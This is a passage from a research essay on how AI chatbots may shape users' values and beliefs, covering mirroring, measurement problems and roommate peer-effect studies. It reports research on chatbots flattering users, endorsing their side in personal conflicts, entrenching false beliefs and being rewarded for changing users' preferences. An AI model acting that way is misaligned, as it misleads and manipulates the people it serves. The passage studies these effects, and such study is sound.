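
Participants in the experiment by Eder and colleagues rated a chatbot that agreed with them as more persuasive, but they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. If people choose chatbots they rate highly, they will tend to choose those least likely to change their minds. Users would then most resemble the chatbots that influence them least.

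Some of that opinion change may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to move toward the average when measured again. Someone who gives space exploration an unusually low score will tend to give it a slightly higher one the second time, whatever happens in between. This drift looks like persuasion if the chatbot argued for space exploration and like resistance if it argued against it. The experiment did not include a group that answered the questions twice without talking to a chatbot, which would have shown how large the drift was.

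Users can also build the partner they want. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu et al., 2026) analyses 22,374 discussions from Character.AI's Reddit forum and describes users as both performers and directors, who play a role and also shape the character they play it with. The practice extends beyond one app's enthusiasts. In the Elon University survey, 28% of people who used AI socially had told a chatbot how to treat them, and 16% had customised its personality.

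Users may build a companion that doesn't resemble them, such as a strict coach. If they then become more disciplined, the coach may be the cause, but so may the resolve that led them to ask for one.

### An illustrative model of mirroring

Even a randomly assigned chatbot can come to resemble its user through mirroring, where it adjusts its expressed views to match the user's through agreement, memory or personalisation. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates why this makes influence hard to measure.

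Let u be how strongly the woman agrees, from 0 to 100, that her friends ask too much of her. Let m₀ be the view the chatbot would express to a user it knew nothing about, and let s be the degree of mirroring, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The chatbot's stance toward her is

m = (1 − s)·m₀ + s·u

Suppose that each conversation moves her a fraction a of the way toward that stance. Then

change in u = a·(m − u) = a·(1 − s)·(m₀ − u)

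She starts at 80 and the chatbot's default is 40. The table shows one conversation with and without mirroring, and with and without influence.

| Mirroring (s) | Influence (a) | Chatbot's stance | Her change | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 40 | −4 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 76 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 76 | −0.4 | 3.6 |

When a chatbot strongly mirrors a user, the two agree closely even if the chatbot has no influence on her. They still look far apart when it doesn't mirror her, even though it moves her ten times as far. Anyone who judged influence by agreement would wrongly conclude that the mirroring chatbot had influenced her more.

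Small changes can still add up. Without mirroring, each conversation closes 10% of the remaining gap, so half the gap is gone after about 7 conversations. With mirroring, each conversation closes 1%, and closing half the gap takes about 69. After a year of nightly conversations with the mirroring chatbot, she would be at 41. In this model, mirroring delays the chatbot's influence but doesn't prevent it. An experiment with a single conversation with the mirroring chatbot would have to detect a change of 0.4 points. The 41 is not a forecast, because real people forget and their friends pull them back.

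Following users over time does not solve the problem by itself. If everyone has the same chatbot, with the same m₀ and s, its stance toward each user depends only on that user's own views. Under the model, people who start far above 40 will move down and people who start far below it will move up, but regression to the mean produces much the same pattern. To separate the chatbot's influence from regression to the mean, a researcher needs chatbots whose stances differ for reasons unrelated to the user, for instance because the researcher set m₀ at random.

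### How much chatbots mirror

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) measured something close to s. For two weeks, 38 American students used the study's chatbot for their everyday questions. The researchers then gave several models ten accounts of personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Each account ended with the narrator asking whether they were wrong, and the models answered with and without a participant's chat history.

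Without any history, Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault with the narrator in 30% of its replies. Adding a memory profile, a summary of what the participant had revealed, raised that share by 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Mirroring therefore varies by product, and a new version can change it. Some of the increase was not a response to the user, since unrelated conversations of the same length made Llama 4 Scout more agreeable by 15 points.

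Political views show a similar pattern. Participants found a model's explanations of policy closer to their own views only when the model had guessed those views correctly. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT tailored its answers on other subjects after receiving statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters. Without such statements, its answers most resembled those it gave to left-leaning users.

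*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found that AI systems accommodate conservatives more than liberals when users state their identity. Under the model above, this could happen if the systems' default leans left, because the same degree of mirroring would then produce a larger adjustment for conservatives, who are further from that default.

Broad values are harder to mirror because users seldom state them, but a chatbot can infer them to some extent. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with a companion for a month, and an AI then predicted their answers to a questionnaire on Schwartz's values. The predictions matched the participants' answers moderately well but overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. A chatbot that mirrored these estimates would show users a slightly more independent-minded version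 of themselves, which could itself influence them.

The largest study of expressed values is *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It used Claude to label the values in 308,210 conversations. Claude and the user expressed the same value in 20.1% of conversations where Claude supported the user's stated values, 15.3% where it reframed them, and 1.2% where it strongly resisted them. Some of this difference comes from how the conversations were classified, because they counted as supportive when Claude reinforced the user's values. The labels also do not record who expressed a value first, so they cannot show whether Claude picked it up from the user or introduced it.

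### Agreement that entrenches

Agreement can make people more certain of a view without changing it, so the illustrative model is probably wrong to assume that a chatbot which agrees completely has no effect. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how this could happen even to someone who reasons well. Suppose a person has to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, and guesses that it is even numbers in order. A chatbot designed only to agree offers 8, 10, 12 as another example. If the person takes this as independent evidence, they become more confident. But the chatbot chose the example to fit the guess, so the example can't show whether the rule is instead any three increasing numbers.

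*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who update their beliefs by the laws of probability. The more sycophantic the chatbot, the more often these users became at least 99% sure of something false, and half of them did when the chatbot was completely sycophantic. These are simulations, but they suggest that a chatbot could make users more certain of what they already believe, which studies of opinion change could miss. The woman might stay at 80 all year while becoming much harder to talk out of her view.

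Disagreement may also harden some people's views. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that chatbots arguing from a political standpoint shifted the attitudes of its 336 participants overall. But a reading of the conversations suggested that people with more extreme views may become more entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them. If so, the model's assumption that the pull simply grows with the distance between the user's views and the chatbot's is wrong.

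### Where the reflection problem applies

A chatbot that mirrors its user creates a problem similar to Manski's reflection problem. The chatbot's stance depends on the user's, much as a group's average depends on its members, so a regression cannot separate the chatbot's influence from whatever else tends to happen to people with that stance. Data from a single point in time could result from chatbots shaping users or from users shaping chatbots.

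The analogy fails on timing. Manski's group has reached an equilibrium, in which everyone has already responded to everyone else, and the researcher sees only the result. In a conversation, the user and the chatbot take turns, and the software can store every message. The chatbot's later replies cannot have influenced the user's first message.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) uses this order to estimate influence in both directions from chat logs. Users tended to cause sharper immediate shifts in what the chatbot wrote, but their effect was detectable for only four messages, compared with nine for the chatbot's effect on users.

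As with Pat and Lee, though, order alone does not prove influence. A user who is becoming delusional for other reasons will write increasingly strange messages, and a chatbot that picks up the theme early will seem to have caused the delusion. Logs also record what people write, which may differ from what they believe, and don't record how the woman treats her friends.

### Feedback through training

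Chatbots also adapt to users over longer periods, because companies train them partly on users' feedback. The default m₀ may therefore come to reflect a product's users. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) found that feedback from politically different audiences can make initially identical models diverge. In an experiment it draws on, people chose among four AI systems and repeated their previous choice 71% of the time. Partisans differed considerably in their choices, although the systems themselves probably differed little. If conservatives settle on one brand and liberals on another, each brand could become more like its users without changing anyone's mind.

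Training could also encourage a chatbot to influence its user's preferences. A system trained to win approval can do so by giving people what they already like or by changing what they like. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that common training methods may reward changing people's preferences, because these methods treat preferences as fixed.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) combines both directions in a mathematical model of one chatbot and many users. The chatbot learns each user's belief and gives it some weight. It reports a combined belief to the users, who give that some weight too. The users do not realise that their own views are part of what they hear, so they count the same evidence twice. If the number of users multiplied by the two weights exceeds 1, the whole group ends up confident in something false. With 100 users,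 weights slightly above 0.1 are enough. The model leaves out fact-checking and other sources of information that could break the loop.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of this feedback in about 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. After some switches to a new version, the ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages became less diverse. They call this early-stage evidence, which seems right, because over the whole period diversity on their main measure fell among GPT-4 conversations but rose among GPT-3.5 conversations. People may also ask a new version different questions.

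### When everyone has the same peer

Diversity is worth measuring because a shared chatbot could change a whole population without making its users differ from one another. In Elon University's survey, 83% of the social users of AI had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 64% had used Gemini, as if a university had assigned nearly every student one of two roommates.

Suppose ChatGPT moved all its users 3 points toward valuing independence over duty. Comparing these users with each other would reveal the shift only if heavier users had moved further. Comparing them with Gemini's users would miss any shift that both chatbots cause, and the two may be similar. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* cites a study in which 25 of 26 models scored in the left-libertarian quarter of a political questionnaire, although a model's answers to such questionnaires depend heavily on the prompt.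 Researchers could still compare users with non-users, but the two groups may have differed before chatbots, and non-users may be influenced by friends who use them.

A shared chatbot may still detectably reduce how much people's views vary. Suppose three users start at 20, 50 and 80, and each conversation moves them a tenth of the way toward a chatbot that stays at 40. After one conversation they are at 22, 49 and 76. Their average has fallen by only 1 point, but the range has shrunk from 60 to 54. Regression to the mean would not normally narrow the spread of a whole population, since some people drift outward as others drift inward. Narrowing is therefore a warning sign of the chatbot's influence, though a news event that affected everyone could also cause it.

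### What researchers can do with a chatbot

Experiments can avoid the shared-peer problem by giving people different chatbots. Researchers also have more control over chatbots than universities have over roommates. When Eder and colleagues checked their instructions in 50 simulated conversations, a second AI correctly identified the chatbot's assigned opinion in all 50 and its personality in 47. But chatbots told to be extroverted also came across as more agreeable and conscientious, so an experiment on one trait may test several.

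Researchers can also start everyone in a condition with a copy of the same chatbot. Because the chatbot is not a participant, this follows Angrist's advice to separate the people under study from whoever might influence them. But once the chatbot begins to mirror a user, what it says partly reflects that user. Researchers should therefore compare participants by the chatbot disposition they were assigned, not by the views the chatbot later expressed.

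Researchers with complete logs can see exactly what a chatbot said to each participant, but nobody could reconstruct a year of conversations between friends in that detail. Outside experiments, however, companies hold most of this information. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether Character.AI had changed its models during their study, so they did not know whether participants were still talking to the same chatbot a year later.

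Finally, researchers can rerun a conversation, as Jain and colleagues did by asking models the same question with and without a user's history. In the illustrative model, the reply without the history gives m₀ = 40 and the reply with it gives m = 76. Since the woman's own view is 80, the degree of mirroring is (76 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.9. Chatbots vary their wording at random, so researchers need several replies to each question. They can rerun only one reply at a time, because the user's next message responded to the original reply. A trial can go further by randomly assigning personalisation to users, as one of the longer trials did.

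Rerunning the chatbot measures s, but it cannot measure a, the woman's response, because nobody can rerun her year.

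## Measuring values, beliefs and character over time

To estimate how a chatbot affected a user, researchers can question the user at the start and end of a year and compare the answers with those of people who did not use one. The user's answers may change because of the chatbot, but also because the user is in a different mood, understands a question differently or has guessed what the researchers hope to find.

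Beliefs about facts are the easiest to measure, because researchers can check them against records such as a user's messages to friends. Researchers can also ask users how sure they are of a belief, from 0 to 100%, which would show whether a chatbot had made them more sure of it without changing the belief itself. Values and character are harder to measure because there is no such record of them.

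### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes four questionnaires for measuring values. The most detailed, the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR), has 57 one-sentence portraits of a person, such as "It is important to her never to annoy anyone". Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Most finish in four to eight minutes.

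The PVQ-RR has three portraits for each of 19 values, which subdivide the original ten. Benevolence, for example, splits into caring for people close to oneself and being someone they can depend on. The values form a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Researchers often combine them into four broad groups. Openness to change (independence and novelty) lies opposite conservation (security, tradition and conformity), and self-enhancement (success and power) lies opposite self-transcendence (concern for other people and nature).

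People use rating scales differently. As *Deflecting the Value Compass* points out, someone who rates every portrait 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates every portrait 3. Schwartz therefore recommends centring, which means subtracting a person's average rating across all the portraits from their score on each value. A centred score shows how important a value is to someone compared with their other values.

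As a side effect, centring makes the scores sum to roughly zero, so if one rises, others have to fall. Suppose the woman fills in the questionnaire in January and December and, for simplicity, that the four groups have equal numbers of portraits.

| Value group | Rating in January | Rating in December | Centred in January | Centred in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4 | 4 | 0 | −0.5 |
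| Self-enhancement | 3 | 5 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Conservation | 4 | 4 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Self-transcendence | 5 | 5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Average | 4 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

Her centred score for self-transcendence has halved, although she rated those portraits exactly as before. The lower score correctly reflects that success now matters as much to her as other people do, but it would be wrong to report that she cares less about other people than she used to. Researchers can avoid this mistake by publishing the uncentred ratings too, as *Deflecting the Value Compass* does. These would also show if she had come to care more about everything, which centring hides.

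Scores for the broad groups of values can hide the change that matters most here. If the woman cared less about her friends but more about the environment, her score for self-transcendence might not change. *Deflecting the Value Compass* split the PVQ-RR into three sets of 19 portraits so that nobody saw the same portrait twice in one session. Scores on these short forms closely matched those on the full questionnaire for the four broad groups, but one portrait per value is too few to measure benevolence alone. A study that surveys people once a year can use the full questionnaire, which takes eight minutes.

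### Questionnaires about moral judgement and character

In other studies, people judge short stories called vignettes. Participants in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* rated how immoral the behavior in each story was on a nine-point scale, including one in which a manager promoted a relative who performed poorly. Vignettes are sensitive to small shifts in judgment, but a person's view of nepotism reveals little about how they treat others.

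Personality inventories ask people to describe themselves, and most cover five broad traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness. *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* uses an inventory that is closer to what philosophers mean by character. It measures character strengths such as honesty and kindness, with ten statements for each strength and 240 in total.

Other questionnaires measure a single virtue. *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility* includes statements such as "I like to be the smartest person in the room", where agreement suggests a lack of modesty. Humility is hard to measure by self-report because people who rate themselves as very humble may not be.

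### How stable adult values are

To recognise a change that a chatbot caused, researchers need to know how much people's values change without one. The usual measure is the retest correlation, which is 1 if people keep exactly the same positions relative to one another and 0 if their first scores do not predict their later ones.

*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues) followed 270 people in their twenties for eight years. Retest correlations averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) surveyed 1,599 Dutch adults seven times over 12 years. Its correlations were lower, averaging 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 between the first and the last.

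The Dutch figures suggest that most of the instability in people's values is noise in their answers. The correlation drops only slightly, from 0.53 over one or two years to 0.44 over 12. If people's values had changed a great deal, it should have dropped much further. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives 0.83, a rough estimate of how stable the values would look over 12 years without that noise.

Younger people changed more in the Dutch study, where the 12-year correlation was 0.34 for millennials, the youngest generation, and 0.47 for baby boomers. This matters because people who use chatbots for emotional support are often young adults. Researchers also know little about how the PVQ-RR's 19 values normally develop in adults. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, by Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues, was the first study to follow all 19 values over time, and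 its participants were 465 high-school students.

A retest correlation can be high even when everyone's values have changed. If every user of a chatbot came to value tradition one point less, their positions relative to one another would stay the same and the correlation would be 1. Average values do change with age. Among the people in their twenties, conservation and self-transcendence became more important over the eight years, and achievement became less important. If a 24-year-old talks to a chatbot for four years and comes to care more about security, the change may be due to age rather than the chatbot.

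### Lasting change and temporary movement

A change in a person's answers between two surveys may be permanent or may be gone by the next survey. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) devised a test to distinguish permanent from temporary change, using answers from people who were asked the same question three times.

Two models describe how people answer the same question over time. In the active updating model, people start from their previous answer and adjust it, so a change lasts until something else moves them. In the settled dispositions model, people have a fixed position formed before the study began, and their answers stray from it only temporarily.

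Suppose the woman's agreement that her friends ask too much of her, from 0 to 100, is 50 in the first survey and 80 in the second. If she has updated her view, the best guess for the third survey is 80. If she has a settled view, 50 and 80 are equally good clues to it, and the best guess is their average, 65. Kiley and Vaisey combine the two models in one equation:

expected y₃ = α + β·[φ·y₂ + (1 − φ)·y₁]

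Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are a person's three answers, and α is a constant. β measures how well the earlier answers predict the last one, and φ is the share of that prediction that comes from the second answer rather than the first. If views are settled, the two earlier answers should count equally, making φ 0.5. The closer φ is to 1, the stronger the evidence of updating.

Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed American adults three times over four years. They found no evidence of updating for 75 of the questions (about 40%). φ was only slightly above 0.5 for most of the rest.

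One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of the 257, or 129, should have given their new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. That leaves about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, who seem to have changed their minds for good. Three-quarters of the other questions showed even less updating.

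There were exceptions. On some questions, people under 30 updated their views more than older people did. Many people changed their views on gay rights, which were the subject of intense public debate at the time. Changes in churchgoing and gun ownership also tended to last, and Kiley and Vaisey suggest that new friends, or a gun in the house, help to maintain them. A companion that remembers a user's new opinion and keeps endorsing it might have a similar effect, but this is speculation, since the interviews took place between 2006 and 2014.

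Later studies differ on how common lasting change is, but agree that it is small. Vaisey and Kiley's *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021) applied a different statistical method to the same questions and found that the settled model fitted better in 71% of 536 comparisons and the updating model in 16%. Lersch's reply, *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), used panels that ran for longer. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, reports that Lersch found some lasting change on 297 of 428 questions, but that it averaged only 0.07 standard deviations over ten years.

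Edelmann and colleagues then used 609 questions from seven panels in five countries to measure how much such change contributes to differences in people's answers. They set aside temporary movement and error, then divided the remaining differences into those that existed when the study began and those that came from changes during it. For the typical question, changes during the study accounted for about 9% of the remaining differences.

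A lasting shift in values of 0.20 standard deviations, the size of the effect on social satisfaction in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, would be nearly three times the shift Lersch found over ten ordinary years.

The three-survey test has two weaknesses for studying chatbots. Random error in people's answers pushes φ toward 0.5, so noisy questions can hide real updating. The constant α also absorbs any shift that moves everyone in the same direction. If a popular chatbot made all its users slightly less traditional, the test would not detect it unless the researchers also surveyed non-users.

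### Regression to the mean

Temporary movement also distorts comparisons between two surveys. Suppose a scale of impatience with friends has an average of 5 and a retest correlation of 0.7, and the woman scores 7.5 in the week she first tries a chatbot. She is probably more impatient than most people, but she was probably also having a bad week. If the average and spread of scores stay the same, her expected second score is

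5 + 0.7 × (7.5 − 5) = 6.75

She should appear 0.75 points more patient even if the chatbot has no influence on her. Many people turn to a companion when they are at a low point, so simple before-and-after comparisons will tend to make chatbots look more beneficial than they are. These comparisons can also hide harm. If the chatbot had made her 0.75 points less patient, her score would be 7.5 both times.

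Comparing her with a non-user who also scored 7.5 can also create a false effect, because people's scores move toward the average of their own group. Suppose people who take up companions have an average impatience score of 7, while other people average 5. The non-user's expected second score is 6.75, as before, but the woman's is 7 + 0.7 × (7.5 − 7) = 7.35. The chatbot would appear to have made her 0.6 points more impatient, although it had no effect. Random assignment avoids this problem because both groups then have the same expected average. Without it, measuring people several times before they start using a companion gives a better estimate of their usual scores.

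Regression to the mean can also affect experiments if the treatment depends on the first score. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's first rating was high and for strictness when it was low. However, the study reports a check that ruled regression out.

### Other reasons for a change in answers

Participants who guess the purpose of a study may give the answers they think the researchers want. *Deflecting the Value Compass* told participants that the study was about giving advice and assessing language models, and revealed only at the end that it was also about values. Concealing the purpose is feasible for half an hour, but in a study lasting years, participants who keep answering questions about their chatbot and their values will probably guess it.

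In some studies, participants know what change is being measured. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?* describes a randomised trial of the PEACH app, in which 1,523 adults tried to change a personality trait of their choice. A chatbot coached them twice a day for three months, and those who received the coaching reported greater change in the trait they had chosen. They may well have changed, but their hope of changing could also have influenced what they reported.

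People may also start to understand the questions differently, which psychologists call response shift. After a year of talking to an AI companion that never loses its temper, a user might hold herself to a higher standard of patience. She would then rate herself as less patient than before, even if she treated her friends the same way.

*Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* applied a standard check to the PEACH trial data, testing whether each question relates to the underlying trait in the same way before and after the coaching. This check can reveal that people's understanding of some questions has changed. But if the woman applied her stricter standard to every question about patience, the result would look the same as a real decline in patience.

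Questions can also mean different things to different groups. Schwartz examined 90 samples of people who had filled in the PVQ-RR, and the answers distinguished all 19 values in only 65% of the samples. The questionnaire generally worked better in large samples and in richer countries. A study that compared users in several countries could therefore mistake a difference in how people read the questions for a difference in values. Users and non-users in the same country may also read the questions differently. Someone who counts an AI companion among her closest friends may be thinking of it when she says she cares for the people around her.

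Finally, a chatbot may have written the survey answers. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, warns that this danger is severe. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that such warnings exaggerate the danger and conflate distinct risks. One of these researchers works for Prolific, which recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes an analysis, also with authors from Prolific, that found little sign of chatbot-written answers so far. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher not involved in the work, called the analysis rigorous but noted that people sometimes use language models to write fraudulent answers.

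In a study of companions, real participants who get a chatbot's help with their answers are a bigger worry than fake participants, because regular users have a chatbot at hand. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* compared answers people wrote before ChatGPT existed with answers from language models. The models' answers were more alike and more positive, especially when they described social groups. If heavy users let a chatbot write for them, their answers will resemble the model's and one another's, which is the same pattern researchers would expect if the chatbot had changed their views. Blocking pasted text, as *Deflecting the Value Compass* did for written advice, makes it harder to submit a chatbot's answers, and interviewing people in person would mostly prevent it.

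### Behaviour and the reports of friends

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by watching what people do. Kirk and colleagues, for instance, gave participants a chance to say goodbye to their chatbot, but this measures attachment rather than character. The usual tests of generosity and trust are economic games. In the dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger.

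The evidence is mixed on how stable people's choices in such games are. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* cites retest correlations of 0.57 to 0.63 over six weeks, but only 0.36 over 124 days. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, which studied more than 7,000 people in four countries, found that cooperation was stable across settings and over time. Games are probably too noisy to show that one person has changed, but they may be good enough to compare the averages of large groups.

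A more serious doubt is whether people behave in games as they do elsewhere. *Variability in repeated economic games* cites a review by Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, who found a correlation of just 0.14 between choices in games and social behaviour in the field.

Repeating the games causes a further problem. In *The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games* (Brosig-Koch, Riechmann and Weimann, 2017), people who played several times became less generous, and by the last round pure selfishness could explain most of their decisions. Perhaps they no longer felt they had to impress the experimenters, or felt that their earlier generosity had earned them the right to be selfish. Without a control group, researchers studying companions could easily mistake this decline for an effect of the chatbot.

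Self-reports are steadier than measures of behaviour. *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour* repeatedly tested 90 people who received no training. The average retest correlation was 0.86 for how helpful people said they were, 0.69 for altruistic behaviour and 0.52 for behaviour that followed social norms. But a steady self-report may only show that people keep describing themselves the same way.

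Friends and relatives can report behaviour that researchers don't see in a laboratory, and they often disagree with the person they describe. In *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, the typical correlation between self-ratings and other people's ratings of character strengths was 0.37, and for honesty it was 0.17. In the study of intellectual humility, the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.47, although the raters had known the participants for 14 years on average.

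These figures do not show who is right. A friend cannot see a lie that succeeds, and the woman may be hiding her anger during calls that her friends remember as pleasant. Little research has examined whether friends notice when someone changes. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* reports that few studies follow both kinds of rating over time and that their results are inconsistent, although one study of 1,630 older adults found strong agreement.

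The full PVQ-RR, a self-report questionnaire, is a reasonable measure of values for a study lasting years, because people have some authority on what matters to them. Researchers need at least three surveys to tell lasting change from temporary movement. Character is partly how people act, so self-reports are not enough to measure it. If the woman says she has become less patient but her friends have noticed nothing, she may only have raised her standards. She may also miss a change that her friends notice, perhaps because a sycophantic chatbot has been assuring her every evening that the fault is theirs. Researchers should therefore recruit several friends and relatives at the start, before she has drifted away from any of them, and avoid telling them whether she has been assigned a chatbot. They could also record a simple behavior, such as how long she stays on the phone.

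## What random assignment of human peers has shown

In 1993, Dartmouth College began assigning new students to rooms by chance. Each student answered four questions about smoking, music, late hours and tidiness. The housing office sorted the forms into piles by gender and answers, shuffled each pile by hand and dealt the students into rooms. *Peer Effects with Random Assignment* (Sacerdote, 2001) used this lottery to study 1,589 students. Their academic records from before college did not predict those of their roommates, whereas the two were highly correlated in classes that entered before the lottery.

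### Grades, fraternities and majors

Students whose roommates arrived with academic records in the top quarter had first-year GPAs that were, on average, 0.06 points (about 0.14 standard deviations) higher than those of students with roommates from the middle half. After Sacerdote adjusted for the students' own records, the estimate fell to 0.05 and became less certain. Having a roommate from the bottom quarter made no detectable difference.

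Roommates' first-year grades also moved together. When one student's average was a standard deviation higher, the other's was about 0.1 standard deviations higher. A noisy corridor could have affected both students, so Sacerdote also compared each student's grades with those of a randomly chosen neighbour on the same floor, and found no relationship. This makes the corridor an unlikely explanation, but a problem within the room, such as a broken heater, could still have affected both roommates' grades.

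By the final year, the grades of former roommates were unrelated too. Only 16% of students kept a roommate after the first year, so the influence seems to have faded once they lived apart. It may grow when people stay together. *Heterogeneous peer effects of college roommates on academic performance* followed 5,272 undergraduates who kept the same roommates until graduation, and their grades generally became more alike over time. But students who room together for longer also share more of the same good and bad luck, which could make their grades more alike even if they don't influence each other.

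First-year roommates at Dartmouth influenced whether students joined a fraternity or sorority, but had no detectable influence on their choice of major. Students were 8 percentage points more likely to join a house if their roommate did, although nobody could join before the second year. When both roommates joined, 27% of pairs chose the same house, compared with 5% expected by chance. Perhaps roommates mattered more for this decision because two friends can join a house together, while a major depends more on what each of them enjoys and is good at.

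### Why researchers measure the roommate first

Using what a roommate said about their faith before the two met avoids the reflection problem, since the student cannot have affected that answer. But it does not show how a devout roommate exerted any influence. For two roommates in the linear-in-means model, where b is the effect of the roommate's current devotion, c that of a person's own upbringing and d that of the roommate's upbringing,

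total effect of own upbringing = (c + bd)/(1 − b²)

total effect of roommate's upbringing = (bc + d)/(1 − b²)

The totals are 1.33 and 0.67 both when b = 0.5, c = 1 and d = 0 and when b = 0, c = 1.33 and d = 0.67. In the first case the student copies the roommate's current behavior, while in the second the roommate's influence comes only from their background. The lottery shows that a devout roommate makes a difference of 0.67, but not which of these cases is true.

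### Racial attitudes

Racial attitudes are closer to values than grades are. In *Empathy or Antipathy?* (2006), Boisjoly, Duncan and colleagues studied white students at an American state university that assigned many of its roommates by computer. They surveyed the students two to six years after the students started college, when most no longer lived with their first roommate. Students whose first roommate was black supported affirmative action more than those whose first roommate was white, by a third to a half of a standard deviation. They also reported nearly three more comfortable interactions a month with people of other races.

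Half a standard deviation is a large effect, but the estimate depends on only 35 white students, out of 1,278, who had a black roommate. The standard errors for the affirmative action questions were a little over 0.2, so an estimate much below 0.4 would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In a study this small, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large. Boisjoly and colleagues suggest treating their analysis as a pilot study.

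They found no detectable change in the racial mix of students' friends. By contrast, *Testing Intergroup Contact Theory Through a Natural Experiment* (Albuja, Gaither and colleagues, 2024) found that students with a roommate of another race had more friends of other races, whether they had chosen the roommate or the university had assigned one at random. They also behaved more positively when they met someone new of another race, so the evidence comes from conduct as well as questionnaires.

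Neither study shows which of the roommate's traits mattered, because a housing lottery cannot vary one trait and hold the others fixed. In Boisjoly and colleagues' lottery, black students' support for affirmative action was almost two standard deviations higher than white students'. A white student with a black roommate might have changed because of getting to know a black person, or because of living with someone who argued for affirmative action. In the second case, a white roommate with the same opinions might have had the same effect.

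### Political views and voting

*College roommates influence each other's political ideology* (Strother, 2021) reports a survey of about 1,600 first-year students at two American universities by the political scientist Logan Strother and colleagues. The students placed themselves on a five-point scale from far left to far right in August 2009 and again the following spring. Only 24% changed their answer, and the changes were minor.

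Times Higher Education's *US students come round to room-mates’ political views* (2020) reports that, among students who had a roommate with different politics and who changed their answer about their own, more than three-quarters moved towards the roommate. This figure probably overstates the roommates' influence, because random noise in the answers would also look like movement towards the roommate. For example, a student on the far left can only move right, and any roommate with different politics must be to the student's right.

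Comparing students who gave the same answer in August but had different roommates is more informative. *College students' political views shift closer to their roommates' views over time* (Ellwood, 2021) reports that the roommate's August answer still predicted the student's spring answer after Strother and colleagues controlled for the student's own August answer. They call the influence modest. Their study ended with the first year, so it cannot show whether the influence lasted.

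*Parents, Peers and Political Participation* (Gomez and Pietryka 2025) describes an earlier roommate study by David Nickerson that covered a wide variety of subjects. Roommates detectably changed students' opinions on only two political questions, about George W. Bush and gay people. When researchers test many questions, a few will often show a statistically significant effect by chance.

Gomez and Pietryka used public voting records, which do not depend on students' honesty or memory. They studied 225 pairs of roommates whom Florida State University had randomly assigned in 2016. In the 2018 midterm elections, both roommates voted or neither did in 60% of the pairs, compared with an average of 54% when the researchers used a computer to repeatedly reshuffle students among similar rooms. The gap was 3 points in 2016, which could have been chance, and they detected no effect in 2020, when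 most students voted. The 2018 result is some evidence that influence can outlast a shared room, perhaps because voting becomes a habit.

### Changing more of a person's company

A roommate is only one of the people a student meets. Gomez and Pietryka also recount a study of Bennington College, a women's college in Vermont, in the 1930s. Most of the students came from conservative families, became more liberal at college and were still liberal 50 years later. People hope or fear that a chatbot could cause this kind of lasting change. But the women chose their friends at Bennington, so the study cannot separate the influence of those friends from the reasons for choosing them.

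From 2007, Delhi's government required elite private schools to reserve 20% of their places for poor children, who paid no fees. Rao (2019), in *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt*, studied the effect on their rich classmates in a sample of 2,364 students from 17 schools. The rule allowed a better comparison because new intakes included many more poor children than older year groups in the same schools, and some schools were exempt or complied later.

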